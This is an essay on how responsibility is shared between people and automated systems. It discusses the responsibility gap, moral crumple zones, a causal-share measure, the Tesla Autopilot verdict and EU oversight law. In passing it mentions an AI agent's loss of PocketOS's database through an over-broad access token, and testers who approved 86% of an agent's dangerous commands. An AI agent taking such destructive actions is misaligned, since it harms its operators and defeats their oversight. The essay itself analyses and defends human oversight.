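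The rule fails most badly when a machine does the whole task and a person keeps all the responsibility. Suppose a company makes one analyst answerable for every account its software suspends at night, but only a manager can restore an account or change the settings. The analyst cannot prevent or reverse a wrongful suspension, and the manager, who can do both, has little reason to hurry because the analyst will take the blame.

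Responsibility can also separate from control when a driver and a car each act as if the other were steering. The HAVEit cars therefore gave up control only after a clear sign that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver did not respond, the car stopped safely on its own.

In one case, the engineers knowingly broke their own rule against giving the driver authority without ability. If an emergency was too sudden for the driver to handle, the car took over, but the driver could still override it. The engineers accepted this because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the car.

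### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Traditionally, a manufacturer is responsible for a machine's defects and an operator for its misuse, because each can know how the machine will behave. A machine that changes its own rules through experience may do something neither could have predicted. Matthias reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that they cannot control what they cannot predict. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody is responsible.

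If an intruder slowly corrupts a hospital's learning intrusion detector with misleading data, the developer has not seen that data, and the hospital did not choose the rule the detector learned from it.

The argument is weak because an action can be unpredictable even when its risk is foreseeable. The hospital may be unable to foresee which mistakes the detector will make, but it can foresee that a detector learning from live traffic will make some. It can limit what the detector does, test each update, or decide not to use it. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction, similarly holds that responsibility always belongs to people, often to groups and organisations.

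The law can also make someone pay without finding anyone morally at fault. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. These rules narrow the responsibility gap for people who seek compensation.

A more radical objection is that looking for one responsible party is a mistake. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, discuss a wristband that senses stress in a child with obsessive-compulsive disorder and prompts him to use what he learned in therapy. The therapists depend on sensor data they only partly understand, and on parents and technicians they cannot direct. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises from the relations between the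 people and machines involved and cannot be attributed to any of them separately.

Kropp and Renner are right that each participant may know too little to prevent a harm alone. But an injured child needs someone to claim against, and when everyone shares a duty, each person can easily leave it to the others. Kropp and Renner also observe that responsibility becomes more fragmented when participants coordinate less. This is a reason to agree on specific duties before using the device, such as who checks the sensor and who can stop the trial.

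### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is blaming a person who had too little control to deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

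On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking during automated driving and relied on a safety driver, who was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

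The driver bore some of the responsibility, because she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, and only she faced criminal charges. But the investigators also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Uber had made safety depend on someone paying constant attention to a car that usually drove itself, and decades of research had shown that people do this badly.

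Courts sometimes hold people further up the organisation responsible. After the mid-air collision at Überlingen, the controller on duty was an obvious person to blame, and in 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him. But other people had arranged or tolerated the conditions in which the controller was working that night, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

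Abbink says that in simulation studies, people held drivers of automated cars responsible even when they knew the drivers could not reasonably be blamed. If jurors and managers judge the same way, operators need more protection than a general appeal to fairness. TU Delft's researchers propose making a person's responsibility proportional to their real ability and authority to control the system, much as the HAVEit engineers did.

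### Measuring a person's causal share

Applying that principle requires some way to tell how much a person influences what a system does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, the mathematical measure of uncertainty. In its simplest form, it is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the action that the system finally takes, and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the machine's output:

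H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

H(Z) is 1 bit if the system suspends an account half the time, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and 0 if it always suspends the account. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. Under the model's assumption that this remaining uncertainty can come only from the person, dividing it by H(Z) gives the person's causal share.

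Suppose software recommends suspending half of the accounts under review, and an analyst follows nine in ten of its recommendations, whether they are to suspend or not. The company still suspends half of the accounts, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 10% chance that the analyst did the opposite, which leaves

H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The analyst's causal share is therefore about 47%. The table gives the share for other analysts.

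| How often the analyst follows the software | Causal share |
|---|---|
| Always | 0% |
| 99% of the time | 8% |
| 90% of the time | 47% |
| 50% of the time, by tossing a coin | 100% |

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a hypothetical weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets but leaves the final choice to a person. They expressed how well the machine and the person could each tell the two apart as a sensitivity, which is higher when targets and non-targets produce clearly different readings. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the person's, the person's causal share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. A rational person would seldom have a reason to overrule the machine, even though they always could.

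A person had more influence when they judged the costs of errors differently from the machine. In one case where the machine was three times as sensitive as the person, the person's share rose from less than 10% to between 40% and 50% when the two had thresholds for firing that differed by a factor of more than ten. Someone who is worse than the machine at recognising targets may still hold fire because they care more about avoiding civilian deaths.

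These results assume an ideal operator who is rational, understands the machine's abilities and has evidence that is independent of the machine's. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such evidence. The model also ignores time, so it gives the same result whether the person must approve an action or can only veto it. In practice, these arrangements differ greatly when the person doesn't respond, because the machine then acts unless it needs approval.

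A person's causal share does not measure how much blame they deserve. An analyst who approves everything without looking has a share of zero, but is more to blame than one who checks carefully. If blame were assigned by causal share, people could escape it by neglecting their work. An analyst who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100% but adds only random errors. The share is also an average over many decisions, while a court usually has to judge one. Nor does it divide the machine's part among the people who built the machine, bought it and chose its threshold.

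Douer and Meyer separate causal responsibility from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. The measure is most useful for finding mismatches between these before an accident. If a company expects to hold an analyst answerable for suspensions but calculates that the analyst's share of causal responsibility would be 3%, it should change the job or stop presenting the analyst as the person in control.

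### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

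In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

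The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safety features. The first, in effect an action envelope, would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot in places like the crash site. The second was a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and the third was automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla's appeal. The Chamber argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for no reason and could be hit from behind, and that manufacturers who face huge damages for leaving out such features may stop offering driver assistance.

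The point about needless braking is sound but does not apply to the other two features. A car that refuses to switch on Autopilot does not stop suddenly in traffic. The argument about the accelerator is harder to answer, because a driver who overrides a system takes back some control. But a manufacturer can foresee that drivers will sometimes look away, especially when the car seems to be driving itself.

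The jury's 33% is a judgement about fault, not a measure of causal influence like ResQu's. The crash would not have happened if McGee had watched the road, and on the plaintiffs' account a better design would also have prevented it. When two causes are each necessary, there is no natural way to divide causation between them 67 to 33, so the jury had to compare how badly each side had behaved.

In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would cut them to just under $130 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

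### What European law requires

A damages claim follows an accident, whereas the EU's AI Act sets duties in advance for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

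Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. They also give an overseer some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone, because a company that never trained its analyst, or never gave the analyst the power to reverse a suspension, has broken its own duty.

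The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It allows exceptions, for instance in law enforcement. The second check adds little if both people are looking at the same blurred photograph.

Many of the security and safety systems that act fastest are outside these duties. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own safety laws. It does cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. But its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so software that only stops cyber attacks from spreading would usually not count as high-risk under this category.

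The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in critical infrastructure or recruitment. The later one applies to AI in products that must already meet EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

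Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Suspending an employee's account for half an hour is probably not significant enough, but dismissing the employee because of a security alert would be.

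The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could have an employee approve every automated decision without reviewing it. European data protection authorities have therefore advised that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally makes the final choice.

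The court in effect asked how much the score determined the outcome, which is close to what ResQu is meant to measure. But the law sets no threshold. A lender's staff may follow the score in 99% of cases because they accept it without thinking, or because they check each case and find the score is nearly always right.

### Government guidance on industrial systems and AI agents

Government agencies have given more specific advice for industrial plants, where software controls physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise plant operators to keep people involved in critical decisions and to build in fail-safes. They also say that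 language models are almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions in such plants, and that people are ultimately responsible for safety.

Singapore's government published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends limiting in advance which tools and data an AI agent can use, allocating responsibility among the organisations involved, and requiring human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. It also warns that automation bias can weaken these approvals, and recommends checking whether human oversight works.

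Neither document is legally binding, but a court could use such advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done. After the loss of PocketOS's database, for example, a customer might point out how much the access token allowed the agent to do.

### Authority that cannot be delegated

Most of these rules ask someone to watch a machine or approve what it does. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that this is a fragile safeguard because people watch reliable machines less carefully. They propose building human authority into fixed points of the process, which they call non-delegable junctures. A step is non-delegable if the standards for doing it well are an expression of human authority, so that handing it to a machine, however capable, would destroy what makes the step valid.

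Their example is a research method in which people sort texts, such as interviews, into categories. An AI agent may suggest categories and apply them, but people must choose the concepts that matter in the field, decide whether to accept each change to the categories, and discuss the finished categories with colleagues or the people concerned. The software enforces these steps. The agent that applies the categories cannot start until the discussion has been recorded, and no agent can edit the approved rules.

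A similar design is possible in security, although Lehle and Kaesmayr do not work one out. A hospital could let only people judge how serious it is to lock a nurse out of the drug charts. Its containment software would not run until a named person had approved that judgment and the resulting limits. The software could still suspend accounts within seconds, because a person would have decided beforehand. In Ghanem's scheme, the accountable owner would be the natural choice to give that approval.

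The argument that this decision cannot be delegated rests partly on a definition. If the hospital defines a valid limit as one set by its medical director, no machine can set a valid limit, however good its judgement. The definition does not show that the director's limits protect patients better. The stronger reason for leaving the choice to the director is that patients and staff can hold the director to account for it.

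The software can also enforce only the act of approval, so a director who signs 200 pages of settings without reading them leaves the same record as one who spent a week on them. Lehle and Kaesmayr say that their design shows who authored or approved each step even if the overseers are inattentive, which is true and useful after an accident. They did not test whether the design improves decisions. It is probably more likely to do so than requiring approval for every action, because overseers make few decisions and have time for each.

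### Do duties of oversight produce real control?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green found evidence suggesting that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms appear safe and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to the officials who use the algorithms.

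Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts illustrates the first flaw. The testers could read each command, reject it and stop the agent, so they had much of what a legal duty of oversight would give them. They still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The Baltimore County case failed differently, because reviewers judged the gun alert correctly but the police came anyway. Their review would have met a rule that merely required trained people to check each alert.

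Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review and reject the plan. If the agency couldn't show that its officials catch the algorithm's errors, it would not be allowed to rely on those officials as a safeguard.

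One reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns people working under poor conditions, which the law can improve. Yan's participants, who had few decisions to make and clearly worded prompts, did much better than Anthropic's testers. And the AI Act requires training, authority and a suitable design as well as a person's presence. But to counter automation bias, it mainly requires providers to help overseers stay aware of the danger, and Bahner's experiment suggests that a warning alone does little.

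The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, but sees this as a reason to supervise them too. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux borrows principles from democratic government, such as limited terms of office, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. These principles could help an official who has days to decide a benefit claim, but would do little for an operator who has ten seconds to act.

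A person who contests an automated decision gives the reviewer new information, so the reviewer is much better placed to judge it than someone watching a stream of routine approvals. For example, an employee locked out of an account can explain that the unfamiliar login came from a hotel. The GDPR's right to human intervention may therefore work even where constant monitoring fails, provided that the harm is reversible and people know how to complain.

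Green's demand for evidence is compatible with all of these replies, and companies can meet it at moderate cost. If a company says that an analyst protects employees from wrongful suspension, it can test this by planting 100 wrong suspensions among the real alerts over several months, without locking anyone out, and counting how many the analyst stops. If the analyst stopped only 15, the analyst would be meeting the job description but providing little protection. The company would then have to change the work or tighten the software's limits, and it could no longer reasonably blame the analyst for the other 85.
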